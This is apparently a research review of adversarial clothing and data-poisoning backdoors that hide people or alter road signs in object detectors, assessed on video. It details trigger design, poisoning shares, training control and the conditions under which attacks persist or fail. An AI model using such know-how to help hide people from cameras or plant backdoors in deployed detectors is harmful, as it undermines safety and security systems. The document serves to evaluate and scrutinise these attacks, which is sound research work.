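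The 74% success rate is also an average over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, the wearer counts as hidden even if the detector is 85% confident that a person is there. At the lower thresholds an operator might choose, the success rate would be below 74%. A T-shirt with random colours scored 9% on the same measure, so the adversarial pattern clearly had a large effect.

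When people move, their hands and arms can also cover part of the pattern, a problem Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied in *DePatch*. They argue that in most patches, every part depends on the others, so covering one part can disable the whole. When people covered part of a printed poster with both hands, AdvTexture's success rate was 29% and the cardboard pattern by Thys and colleagues never worked. The DePatch pattern, which was optimised with random pieces missing, succeeded in 81% of frames.

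However, Cheng and colleagues used a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, and they acknowledge that their pattern sometimes made the detector draw a person box in the wrong place.

The driving test by Cao and colleagues measures persistence directly, but under easy conditions. The pedestrian stood still and faced the car, and the researchers filmed with a phone from inside the car. The detector was YOLOv4-tiny, a smaller version of a 2020 model. The test shows that a long gap in detection is possible at close range, but not how often one would occur with people who walk, turn or stand side-on to the road.

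*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tests the narrowest range and describes 1.5 metres as far-range, though a camera above a shop entrance is usually further away. With 20 trials per combination, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

### Distance and viewing angle

The evidence that these attacks weaken is strongest for distance, because several groups found the same pattern. Hu and colleagues found that the average success rate of an adversarial T-shirt fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres. They tested the same three people at each distance, indoors and outdoors. Cheng and colleagues found that AdvTexture clothing succeeded in every sampled frame at 3 metres but in only a third at 4.5 metres. The success rate of their own clothing fell less, from 100% to 86%.

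The likely reason is that a distant pattern covers few pixels. According to Cao and colleagues, patches optimised on small photographs have a related problem with high-resolution driving footage, because pedestrians fill less of the picture.

Being very close to the camera can also weaken an attack. The poster by Thys and colleagues worked in 12% of the frames that Cheng and colleagues sampled at 1.5 metres, 59% at 3 metres and none at 4.5 metres. Someone walking towards a camera with that poster would probably be undetected for only part of the approach.

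The digital tests by Wang and colleagues go up to 9 metres and include random camouflage as a control. The last row below is the difference between the two success rates.

| Distance | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| Difference (points) | 79.1 | 70.4 | 62.9 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

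The attack had a success rate of 61% at 9 metres, but the detector also missed about a third of people in random camouflage at that distance, so the optimised pattern added less than 30 percentage points. None of these studies reports a success rate beyond 9 metres, which leaves out much of what a camera over a car park or a street would record.

The effect of viewing angle depends on how much of the body the pattern covers. A patch on the chest works mainly from the front. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a patterned T-shirt almost always succeeded from the front and back, but less often from the sides, where less of it is visible. A dress with the same kind of pattern succeeded more often than the T-shirt (89% against 77%), and a skirt far less often (29%).

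More recent clothing works over a wider range of angles. Cheng and colleagues report 96% over a full turn, compared with 81% for AdvTexture. In the real-world test by Wang and colleagues, AdvTiles stayed above 90% at most angles, AdvCaT varied widely, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The evidence that full-body patterns can keep working as the wearer turns is good, because it comes from real recordings by three groups, one of which included ordinary clothing as a control.

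The evidence on camera height is weaker. It comes mainly from simulations, because Zhou and colleagues could not set the elevation precisely in their real recordings. This limitation matters for surveillance, where cameras are usually mounted above head height.

### Cloth movement and camera processing

Moving cloth can break an attack that does not allow for it, though few groups have tested this directly. Xu and colleagues showed it by printing the cardboard pattern on a T-shirt, and Zhou and colleagues later extended the finding to whole clips. When Zhou and colleagues left cloth simulation out of the optimisation, the SeqASR in their recordings fell from 86.2% to 56.6%, and the outfit kept its wearer hidden from start to finish in only one clip.

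Fabric type seems to matter much less. Zhou and colleagues simulated denim, cotton and chiffon, and their outfit scored between 90% and 92% on all three. They write that the earlier attacks deteriorated substantially when the material changed, but their results do not support this. AdvTexture ranged from 79.9% to 83.7%, and the other three attacks scored poorly on every fabric, with none varying by more than about four points.

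The evidence on camera processing is the weakest. A camera sharpens, compresses and resizes what it records, and any of these steps could damage a pattern. Cheng and colleagues tested JPEG compression on photographs with their patch pasted in. The detector's average precision, a measure of its accuracy, was close to 100% on the clean photographs. The patch lowered it to 17.8%, and compression raised it to 27.2%, so the attack weakened somewhat but still worked.

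That result may not carry over to video, because video compression also uses similarities between consecutive frames and a moving camera adds blur. A proper test would film the same walks with several cameras, or record uncompressed video and compress it at different strengths.

Resizing video frames can make a large difference to how well a pattern works. Hu and colleagues tested theirs on YOLOv3, which has three separate parts for detecting objects of different sizes. The pattern seemed to work mainly against the part for medium-sized objects, but the people in their videos appeared larger than that. They therefore shrank every frame by half before giving it to the detector, and report an average success rate of 70% on the smaller frames. A real attacker cannot shrink the frames in someone else's camera system. They could stand further away to look smaller, but the camera would then record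 less detail.

### Other detectors, including recent ones

An attacker often does not know which detector a camera system uses. Hu and colleagues made T-shirts against different detectors and tested each shirt on the others. The shirt for YOLOv2 had an average success rate of 74% on YOLOv2, 53% on YOLOv3 and zero on Faster R-CNN. The shirt for Faster R-CNN transferred better. It scored 93% on Faster R-CNN and 62% on YOLOv2, but only 24% on YOLOv3.

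Zhou and colleagues ran the same real recordings through five detectors, and their outfit did better on the ones it was not designed for.

| Detector | SeqASR, simulated | SeqASR, real |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (the target) | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

The simulation greatly overestimated how well the outfit would work against Deformable DETR, the detector whose design differs most from the YOLO models. The outfit's effect probably persists less against Deformable DETR than against YOLOv3, but the comparison across detectors uses frame-level results and does not include NDR.

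There is strong real-world evidence that changing the detector can break an attack, since both groups saw large drops in effectiveness with printed clothes. The size of the drop for a particular pair of detectors is hard to predict.

Results for recent detectors come almost entirely from digital images. Cao and colleagues pasted their patches into photographs and tested YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETRv2, which appeared in 2023 and 2024. Under their zero-overlap rule, the patches succeeded in 34% to 52% of images. On the older detectors, random noise also met that rule in some images, so the optimised pattern may not explain all of this success.

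Wang and colleagues included two newer models, YOLOv13 from 2025 and YOLO26 from 2026. A camouflage pattern they had optimised against YOLOv8 hid the computer-generated person from YOLO26 in 63.2% of images, so YOLO26's newer design does not by itself stop such attacks. But these were separate images, and the result does not show whether a real wearer would stay hidden from YOLO26 for a whole walk.

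Anyone with the 192 recordings by Zhou and colleagues could find out by running YOLO26 on them and calculating the NDR, without making new clothes or filming again.

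## Do backdoors shown on still images still work on video?

Backdoors with physical triggers can work on video, but usually in a smaller share of frames than tests on still images suggest. The size of the drop depends on the model and on how much of its training the attacker controls. Ma and colleagues, who tested a T-shirt trigger on 19 videos, write that backdoors have consistently held up in real-world conditions, whereas adversarial examples often perform poorly. Much of the evidence for that view comes from classifiers, especially face recognition, and the results for detectors are more mixed.

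### From a pasted picture to a moving object

When an attacker uses software to paste a trigger into training images, the model learns a very regular pattern. Every copy has the same colours and sharp edges, faces the camera and often sits on the same part of the object. A real sticker or shirt looks less regular, even in good photographs.

Video adds a second difficulty, because the trigger moves closer, turns, blurs and passes behind objects, whereas a photographer can choose the distance and the moment. The backdoor has to respond to all of these views for its effect to persist.

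The trigger's size in the frame changes the most. A sticker on a road sign that is 24 pixels wide when the camera is 10 metres away is 4 pixels wide at 60 metres and covers a thirty-sixth of the area. Many systems also shrink each frame before the detector processes it. Shrinking a frame from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 would leave the distant sticker less than one pixel wide, too small for any backdoor to respond to.

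A flat trigger also looks half as wide when its wearer has turned 60 degrees away from the camera. Blur depends on speed and exposure time. Someone walking sideways at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 5 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, enough to blur a small sticker by its own width. An arm or a passer-by can cover part of the trigger.

An attacker can prepare for this by using poisoned images that show the trigger in many conditions. But a backdoor that responds to a blurred or half-covered trigger will probably also have more false activations from similar objects.

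### Seven worn objects in 3,205 photographs

Wenger and colleagues avoided the pasting problem in their main experiments by photographing people wearing the triggers. Their ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors for 535 photographs without a trigger and 2,670 with one. The researchers poisoned face recognition models with some of the trigger photographs and tested them on the rest. They ran each attack ten times, each time with a different volunteer as the person the model should wrongly name. The table shows the average success rates on three networks.

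| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |
| No trigger | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last row is the control. With ten people in the data, about one photograph in ten actually shows the chosen person, so a model without a backdoor would score 10%.

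The earrings succeeded 85% of the time on DenseNet, but that model recognised only 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 100% for a clean one, and its owner would surely have noticed. The trigger's position also mattered more on some networks than on others. When the researchers moved the sunglasses and the bandana from the face to the neck, success on VGG16 fell to 81% for the sunglasses and 72% for the bandana. On DenseNet it stayed at 100% and 95%, though accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped to 82% and 64%.

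To imitate poor cameras, Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise, without retraining the models. The two largest triggers, the sunglasses and the bandana, kept working even when these changes noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. With some smaller triggers, attack success and accuracy declined together. This is good evidence that poor image quality alone does not defeat a large trigger on a face. But the photographs otherwise showed the face clearly, while in video, blur often comes with a turned head or a distant face.

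Wenger and colleagues came closest to testing video in a small trial in their supplement. They used a phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a place that did not appear in the training data. Face-detection software extracted still images of faces from the footage, and the backdoored model named the wrong person in 95% of them.

The trial shows that the backdoor carried over to a new place and a different camera. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because the score is only the share of stills in which the backdoor worked. The face-detection step also discards any frame in which it finds no face, such as when someone turns away, so the hardest views may never have been counted. The bandana models reacted to many other accessories, including hats and headbands, so some of the 95% may come from a backdoor that activates very easily.

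Face recognition is also easier to attack than detection. The system crops each face and scales it to a standard size, so a pair of sunglasses always covers roughly the same part of the input. A detector receives the whole scene, where the trigger can appear anywhere and at almost any size. This probably helps explain why pasted-in triggers were an adequate substitute for real ones in the face experiments but a much poorer one on the road.

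### Road signs and cars in 44 videos

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied road signs and vehicles and found that the usual digital poisoning, which works against classifiers, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. Their method, MORPHING, adds pictures of physical triggers to the training images, and they describe it as remarkably successful.

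Doan and colleagues released their test set of 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, including some without triggers. For the road signs, they mounted a phone on a dashboard and drove past at 30 to 80 km/h, filming from 10 to 60 metres away. The triggers were a Post-it note and a flower sticker. For the vehicles, they flew a drone 20 metres above moving cars that had a sticker on top. In their demonstration videos, the triggers cause the detector to label stop signs and other signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In a second set of demonstrations, the detector finds no sign at all.

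At 80 km/h, the car goes from 60 to 10 metres from the sign in 2.25 seconds. A backdoor that worked only within 20 metres would work for less than half a second of that approach, and by then the car would already have read the sign correctly many times.

As with adversarial clothing, there is less evidence than the number of frames suggests. If the intracluster correlation were 0.5, the 32,000 frames would carry about as much information as 88 independent ones.

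In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues later retested several attacks on the physical road signs from this project, using a blue square as the trigger. They noticed that a detector can draw two boxes on one sign, one with the attacker's label and one with the correct label. Non-maximum suppression can keep both boxes because their labels differ. The team therefore reported how often the false label appeared and how often the correct one remained.

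| Detector | Pasted triggers: false label | Pasted triggers: true label survives | MORPHING: false label | MORPHING: true label survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80% | 81% | 77% | 83% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94% | 99% | 76% | 84% |
| DINO | 80% | 22% | 42% | 34% |
| YOLOv5 | 82% | 22% | 74% | 30% |

Digital poisoning worked well on real signs if success only requires the false label to appear. By that measure, the result seems to contradict Doan and colleagues, but on Faster R-CNN the correct label also appeared 99% of the time. A car would then receive both "stop" and "110 km/h" for the same sign, and its response would depend on how its software resolves the conflict. Dunnett and colleagues connect this to how FCOS and Faster R-CNN train, since both allow several boxes to match one object. On DINO and YOLOv5, the false label mostly replaced the true one, so pasted triggers can be enough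 to change a label on some detectors.

Making a sign disappear is harder. The next table compares signs with a pasted-in trigger to signs with a real one. In the last two columns, the attacker also changes the training procedure.

| Detector | Poisoning only: pasted | Poisoning only: real | MORPHING: pasted | MORPHING: real | Control of training: pasted | Control of training: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
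| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 13% | 8% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 64% | 55% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 54% | 51% | 93% | 66% |

Simple poisoning lost a quarter to three quarters of its success on the three detectors where it had worked on files. Even an attacker who controlled the training lost 13 to 34 percentage points. MORPHING lost little, which fits its use of pictures of real triggers, but its success rate was low to begin with.

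That low level does not refute the success Doan and colleagues reported, because Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt MORPHING's hiding attack to work on every type of sign. The adapted version also lowered two detectors' scores on a common accuracy measure, YOLOv5's from 60.9 to 45.6 and DINO's from 59.3 to 41.4. Part of MORPHING's success on these detectors may therefore be ordinary misses by a less accurate model.

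The drop from pasted to real triggers is also partly due to differences between the two tests. The two columns use different collections of images, and the digital test left out signs so small that the trigger would have been under 4 pixels wide. Faster R-CNN, however, missed only about 1% of the real signs under simple poisoning. It therefore rarely misses these signs by itself, and the backdoor must account for almost all of the 62% it missed under the stronger attack.

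*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises these findings as showing that earlier disappearance attacks fail to suppress objects reliably even with extreme poisoning. That summary is fair for Faster R-CNN and FCOS but too strong for DINO, where simple poisoning hid 70% of the real signs.

These rates all count signs one at a time, so they do not show whether a sign stays hidden throughout a car's approach. Someone could measure that from the original videos.

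### A printed T-shirt in nine videos

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed comparison of a backdoored person detector on digital images and on video footage. Their trigger was a picture of a face, which they pasted onto people in the training images and later printed on a T-shirt. The detector was YOLOv5, and the attacker controlled its training.

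In tests on digital files, pasted triggers that scaled with the person hid people in 86% of cases, compared with 31% to 50% for triggers of a fixed size. The researchers then trained a more robust version on deliberately damaged triggers. It had a success rate of 81% on undamaged images and was less affected when they degraded the images. Under light and moderate motion blur, its success rate stayed between 81% and 83%. The two heaviest blur settings reduced the rate to 34% and 15%, because too little of the trigger's detail remained.

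Qian and colleagues next rendered people in computer-generated scenes, where they could change one condition at a time.

| Condition | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Robust backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m away | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 7 m away | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 12 m away | 8% | 13% | 79% |
| Facing the camera | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Turned 30° | 0% | 21% | 75% |
| Turned 60° | 0% | 4% | 29% |

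The ordinary backdoor worked almost perfectly at close range and from the front, but almost never worked at longer distances or other angles. A test limited to those first two conditions would have missed this weakness. The robust version still worked well at a distance, but not with a 60-degree turn. Every rate is a multiple of 1/24, so each is probably based on 24 images, and differences of a few percentage points mean little.

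The real-world test used three corridor videos and six rooftop videos of the T-shirt, all filmed with a phone. The table gives the share of missed detections, and the last column lists it separately for each video.

| Setting | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Robust backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1–5% | 7–22% | 68%, 69%, 41% |
| Rooftop, sun | 1–4% | 3–5% | 63%, 61%, 36% |
| Rooftop, rain | 1–3% | 4–6% | 61%, 78%, 67% |

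The robust backdoor averaged 60% over the nine videos, about 20 points below its score on undamaged files. The ordinary backdoor averaged 8%. The paper calls it only a "baseline" in these tests, but its high score at close range in the rendered scenes suggests it is the version that scored 86% on files. If so, its success rate fell from 86% on files to 8% on video.

This evidence is stronger than most because the test also ran a clean model on the same videos. The clean detector missed the wearer in at most 5% of cases, so the shirt alone rarely hid the wearer, and the backdoor caused almost all of the robust version's success. However, the test has no recordings of the wearer in plain clothes, so it does not show how often the backdoored models miss people in general.

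The results are much less favourable to the attacker for persistence, meaning whether the wearer stays hidden throughout a clip. Even in the attacker's best video, the detector found the wearer about 22% of the time. If one detection is enough to raise an alarm, the attack failed in all nine videos. With so few videos, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

Qian and colleagues found that the attack worked better at short distances and narrow angles, so missed detections probably cluster in the parts of each video where the wearer is close to the camera and facing it. Long gaps in detection are therefore quite possible, but the paper reports only one rate per video.

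The effect of weather is also unclear. The attack did better in rain (69% on average) than in sun (53%), although simulated rain had slightly weakened it on digital files. The three sunny videos alone range from 36% to 63%, so differences in distance or pose could easily explain the gap.

Together with the road-sign results, these videos suggest that pasted-in triggers can carry over to real objects when the attacker controls training. An attacker who can only supply images has a harder task, and their success depends heavily on the detector.

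### Triggers with many views or several objects

More recent attacks try to handle changing views through the choice of trigger. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug and trains on pictures that show it from several viewpoints, with the aim of making the backdoor activate wherever the mug appears, at different sizes and from different sides. This addresses a weakness seen in Qian and colleagues' rendered scenes, where a flat print failed once its wearer had turned far enough. But a mug is small, and training on several viewpoints does not help when the mug covers only a few pixels.

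Two other designs use relations between objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) responds to earlier attacks' dependence on a single trigger and on fragile pixel-level details. In *Phantom* (2026), the trigger is an interaction, such as a person overlapping the targeted object. The backdoor exploits non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, and can make objects appear, disappear, move or change their label.

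Such a trigger could be less sensitive to print quality and lighting, because a detector already has to recognise people and their positions. But it lasts only as long as the interaction. If a person half a metre wide walks at 1.4 metres per second past a stationary person of the same width, the two overlap in the camera's view for about 0.7 seconds, or 21 frames at 30 frames per second. Even a backdoor that worked in every one of those frames would hide its target for less than a second, unless the two people stayed close together.

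The type of test therefore matters even more for backdoors than for clothing. *Phantom* is reportedly effective in physical environments, which could mean photographs, selected frames or continuous video. *DETOUR*'s backdoor activates from several separate viewpoints, but showing that it stays active would require footage in which the mug moves from one view to the next.

### Models that classify whole clips

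The models discussed so far process one image at a time, even when the images come from a video. Video recognition models instead give a whole series of frames a single label, such as "running" or "playing the violin". An attack succeeds if the clip gets the wrong label, so whether the effect flickers from frame to frame is not an issue in the same way.

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) applied image backdoor attacks to video models and found them far less effective. The attacker in this study alters training clips but leaves the labels correct, which makes the tampering harder to spot. A video contains far more data than an image, so a simple trigger competes with more real content, and the problem grows when there are many categories with few examples each. The researchers achieved high success rates by optimising the trigger against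 a model instead of choosing an arbitrary pattern.

A trigger made for still images repeats in the frames of a clip. In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (AAAI 2024), Li, Wang and colleagues argue that existing defences tend to catch triggers added to each frame separately. They instead spread a trigger over time, with changes across the frames that are too faint for a viewer to see. The attack worked on two datasets of human actions and one of sign language.

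Both triggers are digital, so a person walking past a camera cannot activate them. If someone tried to produce such faint changes in front of the lens, the changes would also have to survive the camera's compression. The two studies show that a backdoor can use the time dimension of video, but they do not show that a garment or gesture could serve as the trigger.

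## What did a 19-video test of a clothing backdoor find?

Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in detectors so that a T-shirt costing about $3.50 would hide its wearer, and tested them on 19 short clips. On average, three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in 98% to 99% of frames. Retraining one of these detectors for a new task lowered its rate to 79%. The two-stage detector Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 14% of frames when the attacker could only supply poisoned images.

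An early version of the study, the 2022 preprint *Dangerous Cloaking*, covered 19 videos and the three one-stage detectors. Ma and colleagues presented the revised version at ASIA CCS, a computer security conference, in August 2025. This version adds Faster R-CNN and the case of an attacker who has no control over training.

### One blue T-shirt and 552 poisoned images

The trigger is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the front, which the researchers bought online. They wanted the backdoor to respond only to the combination of colour and bear. Three volunteers were filmed wearing the shirt in blue, black and yellow, and the researchers took 502 frames from the videos. They labelled everyone except the person in blue. The models learned from the black and yellow shirts that the bear alone does not trigger the backdoor.

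The researchers later added 50 images taken in poor light or at long distances. The 552 poisoned images made up just under 4% of the training data, and the rest came from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 labelled categories. The one-stage detectors were YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, which finds objects without the preset box shapes that the two YOLO models use.

The researchers filmed 19 clips with a phone at 60 frames per second, each a single unedited shot. Seventeen last between 6 and 22 seconds, and two from a canteen last about 4 seconds each. The 19 clips total about 11,800 frames. Nobody who wore one of the bear shirts in the clips had appeared in the poisoned images. One clip shows people only from behind, with the bear out of view, so the researchers left that clip out of their averages.

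### Success rates by scene

The table shows the average attack success rate in each scene. All rates use the study's IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Scene | Clips | People in view | Greatest distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small room | 3 | 2–3 | 2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor | 1 | 2 | 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around the wearer | 1 | 2 | 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
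| Open ground outdoors | 5 | 2–6 | 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car-park entrance | 3 | 2–3 | 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court | 3 | More than 10 | 10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Canteen | 2 | Crowd | Under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack worked at least as well in crowds as with two or three people. On the basketball court, the rates for single clips ranged from 98% to 100%. The two YOLO models had their lowest rates in the small room, which the researchers link to its poor lighting.

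However, the scenes differ in several ways. The wearer faced the camera in bright sunlight on the court but turned around in two of the three room clips. Many of the people on the court were playing basketball in the background, and the paper does not report how often anyone passed in front of the wearer. A tester would have to film the same walk with and without other people to isolate the effect of a crowd.

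The canteen clips come closest to a real attack, because nobody except the wearer knew about the experiment. The light was poor, and chairs and tables filled the scene. But the wearer was less than 4 metres from the camera and at most 10 degrees from facing it, and the researchers attribute the perfect score to these conditions. The clips show that the attack still works at close range when people behave naturally. They provide little evidence of how well it would work on a camera that looks down on a busy canteen from the far wall.

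The researchers say the detectors find the wearer whenever the bear is out of view, including in the clip where the wearer turns a full circle and the one where the camera moves from behind the wearer to the front. That is hard to reconcile with the attack's success rates on the full-circle clip, which were 83%, 97% and 100% against the three detectors. If the wearer turns at a steady speed, their back is towards the camera for about half of the circle, so the success rate should be no higher than about 50%.

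The researchers may have counted only the frames in which the bear was visible, but they don't explain this. If they did, the rates describe how well the backdoor works while the bear is in view, and a camera that recorded the whole turn would still detect the wearer.

### What 50 extra images changed

The perfect score for YOLOv3 on the basketball court depends on the 50 images that the researchers added later. Without them, the model missed the wearer in 99%, 72% and 58% of frames in the three court clips. The last clip lasts 9 seconds, so the model detected the wearer for almost 4 seconds in total. The next table compares the two versions of YOLOv3.

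| Scene | 502 poisoned images | 552 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Small room | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| Corridor | 79.3% | 98.1% |
| Camera moving around the wearer | 100% | 100% |
| Open ground outdoors | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Car-park entrance | 84.5% | 100% |
| Basketball court | 76.4% | 100% |
| Average over 16 clips | 85.9% | 97.9% |

The rate rose in 12 of the 13 clips that had room for improvement, probably because the first 502 images contained too few small or dark views of the shirt. The YOLO models also shrink each frame's longer side from 1,920 pixels to 416, which leaves little detail of a distant bear.

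The size of the improvement is less certain, because Ma and colleagues may have used the same clips to find the attack's weaknesses and to measure the improvement. *CIS-BA*, by a different research group, describes the added samples as coming from scenarios in which the attack had performed poorly. Ma and colleagues write that they wanted to make the attack more effective in difficult conditions, but they do not mention using a separate set of clips to identify those conditions. If they used the test clips for this, the higher rates apply to scenes that the attacker has already studied, and the rate in a new place could be lower.

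Some of the test clips may also have been filmed in the same places as the training images. *TransCAB* (2022), a follow-up by the same group with the same shirt, apparently uses the same 16 clips. It sorts its poisoned images into six scenarios and its test clips into six types of scene. If these are the same six, the models were trained on pictures of the shirt on that court and at that car-park entrance.

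The higher rates are still realistic for an attacker who wants to get past one particular camera, because that attacker could visit the location and take pictures there. For a backdoor that has to work anywhere, the rates from before the repair may be a better guide.

*TransCAB* also shows how much the choice of poisoned images can matter. The researchers trained ten YOLOv4 models, each with a different random set of 20 poisoned images. The attack's average success rate was 94% on one model and 59% on another. They compared the sets used for these two models to work out what makes a set effective, then reported rates of 90%, 94% and 91% for three sets that met their criteria.

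But they measured these rates on the same 16 clips. One of the three averages, 94.26%, is also identical to the better random set's average, so it probably comes from that set and adds no new evidence. Chance should matter much less with 552 images than with 20, but Ma and colleagues report only one trained model per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

A better test of the repair would be to fix the 552 images first, then film new clips in new places and run both versions of YOLOv3 on them.

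### After retraining, the backdoor works mainly at close range

Ma and colleagues retrained their backdoored CenterNet to recognise elephants and stop signs as well as the original 20 categories, to imitate a company adapting a downloaded detector. The attack's average success rate fell from 99.0% to 78.5%.

The rates behind that average differed sharply by distance. The rate stayed at 100% in four clips, all with the wearer within 2 metres of the camera. It fell to an average of 71% in the other 12 clips, which include distances of 5 to 10 metres. In the court clips, it dropped from 100% to between 64% and 71%. The lowest rate, 53%, came from the longest clip, which shows only two people, so crowding was not the main problem.

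A plausible explanation is that retraining weakened the backdoor overall. A large, clear view of the shirt still activated it, but a small one often did not. The longer distances matter more for surveillance because few cameras film people from 2 metres away.

### Faster R-CNN: 14% or 94%, depending on the attacker's access

With poisoned data alone, the attack on Faster R-CNN had an average success rate of 14.3%. That average overstates how well the attack usually worked, because two of the three clips from the car-park entrance had rates of 89% and 81%, while the other 14 clips averaged 4%. The third clip from the entrance had a rate of 5%, despite similar light and distance, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Running a clean Faster R-CNN on the two unusual clips would show whether it also fails to detect people on the dark ramp.

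The researchers attribute the low rate to how the model samples background regions during training. The wearer has no label in the poisoned images, so the model should learn to treat the wearer as background. But it trains on only a random sample of background regions, which often leaves the wearer out.

More poisoned images would probably not have solved this. *BadDet+* tested much higher shares of poisoned data in its experiments with road signs and everyday objects. For hiding attacks, the higher shares either helped little or severely reduced the detector's accuracy on ordinary images.

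When the attacker also controlled training and could train the model more often to treat the wearer as background, the average rose to 94.0% with the same poisoned data. Rates ranged from 83% to 93% on the court clips and reached 100% on both canteen clips. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 79.8.

Ma and colleagues conclude that two-stage detectors are harder to attack with poisoned data than one-stage detectors, but their evidence comes from only one two-stage model. In the road-sign tests in *BadDet+*, simple poisoning also mostly failed on FCOS, a one-stage detector. How a detector chooses its training examples may therefore matter more than its number of stages.

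### How often the wearer stayed hidden for a whole clip

The study reports success as a share of frames, but its results for individual clips also show how often the wearer was hidden for a whole clip. The rates have two decimal places, and one frame is about 0.08% of even the longest clip, so a rate of exactly 100% means the attack succeeded in every tested frame. The table leaves out the canteen clips, which the researchers did not use for every model.

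| Model | Average success rate | Clips with 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, 502 poisoned images | 85.9% | 3 of 16 |
| YOLOv3, 552 poisoned images | 97.9% | 11 of 16 |
| YOLOv4 | 98.6% | 9 of 16 |
| CenterNet | 99.0% | 12 of 16 |
| CenterNet after retraining | 78.5% | 4 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, poisoned data only | 14.3% | 0 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, attacker controls training | 94.0% | 4 of 16 |

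Here too, an attack with a high average may not hide the wearer for a whole clip. The retrained CenterNet and the Faster R-CNN with attacker-controlled training each missed the wearer throughout four clips, although their averages differ by more than 15 points. The attack on CenterNet failed mostly in the longer-range clips, while the attack on Faster R-CNN failed a few times in most clips. If one detection is enough to raise an alarm, the two attacks are about equally useful.

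Against the one-stage detectors, the backdoor usually failed only briefly. Its lowest success rate against the final version of YOLOv3 was 83%, in the 6-second clip where the wearer turns a full circle, which means the model detected the wearer for about one second in total.

Two features of the test make these counts favor the attacker. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the wearer may count as hidden even when a box covers their head and shoulders. The two clips with a turning wearer or a moving camera may also leave out the frames in which the bear was not visible. Without those two clips, the wearer would be fully hidden in 10 of 14 clips for the final YOLOv3, 9 of 14 for YOLOv4 and 10 of 14 for CenterNet.

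There are also few clips. If they were independent, 11 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share between about 41% and 89%.

### Other wearers and other shirts

To check whether the backdoor depends on who wears the shirt, Ma and colleagues had five students take turns wearing the blue trigger shirt while the other four stood beside the wearer in the same shirt in other colours. CenterNet missed whoever wore blue and detected the rest, including those in colours that had not appeared in the poisoned images. It also missed a student who wore the blue shirt back to front.

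This shows that the backdoor is not tied to one person's body or face. But the published result is a handful of pictures with no success rate, so it cannot show whether the attack works equally well for all five students. The videos do not settle this either, because the paper uses the same label for the wearer in its scene descriptions and does not say how many different people played the wearer.

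Two further tests examined whether something other than the full trigger could set off the backdoor. In the clip the researchers left out of their averages, three people walk down the ramp into the car park with their backs to the camera. The detector missed the person in the blue shirt in 5 of 661 frames, or 0.75%. The colour blue alone therefore does not activate the backdoor, at least at that distance and in that light.

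The researchers also bought three other blue T-shirts with different patterns and filmed a short video of each. The false activation rates were 0.42%, 14.5% and 0%. They attribute the 14.5% rate to the training images, which included the bear on shirts of other colours but no blue shirts with other patterns. The models had therefore learned in detail which colours to ignore, but not which patterns. The researchers expect that adding such patterns to the training images would reduce false activations, but they did not test this.

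Without a clean model's results, it is unclear how much of the 14.5% comes from the backdoor. Three shirts are also too few for a general estimate. If one of the three causes frequent false activations, the true share among similar shirts could be from about 1% to 91%. An attacker would have reason to worry about false activations, since a stranger who keeps disappearing from the detector's output could reveal the backdoor.

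*CIS-BA* tests false activation more systematically, though with a different kind of trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead. Three of its videos included 3,199 frames in which a person and an umbrella were present but not in the required position. The hiding attack activated in 0.5% of these frames on YOLOv3 and 1.6% on YOLOv8. In the video with the most false activations, many of the affected frames showed the umbrella almost in the right position.

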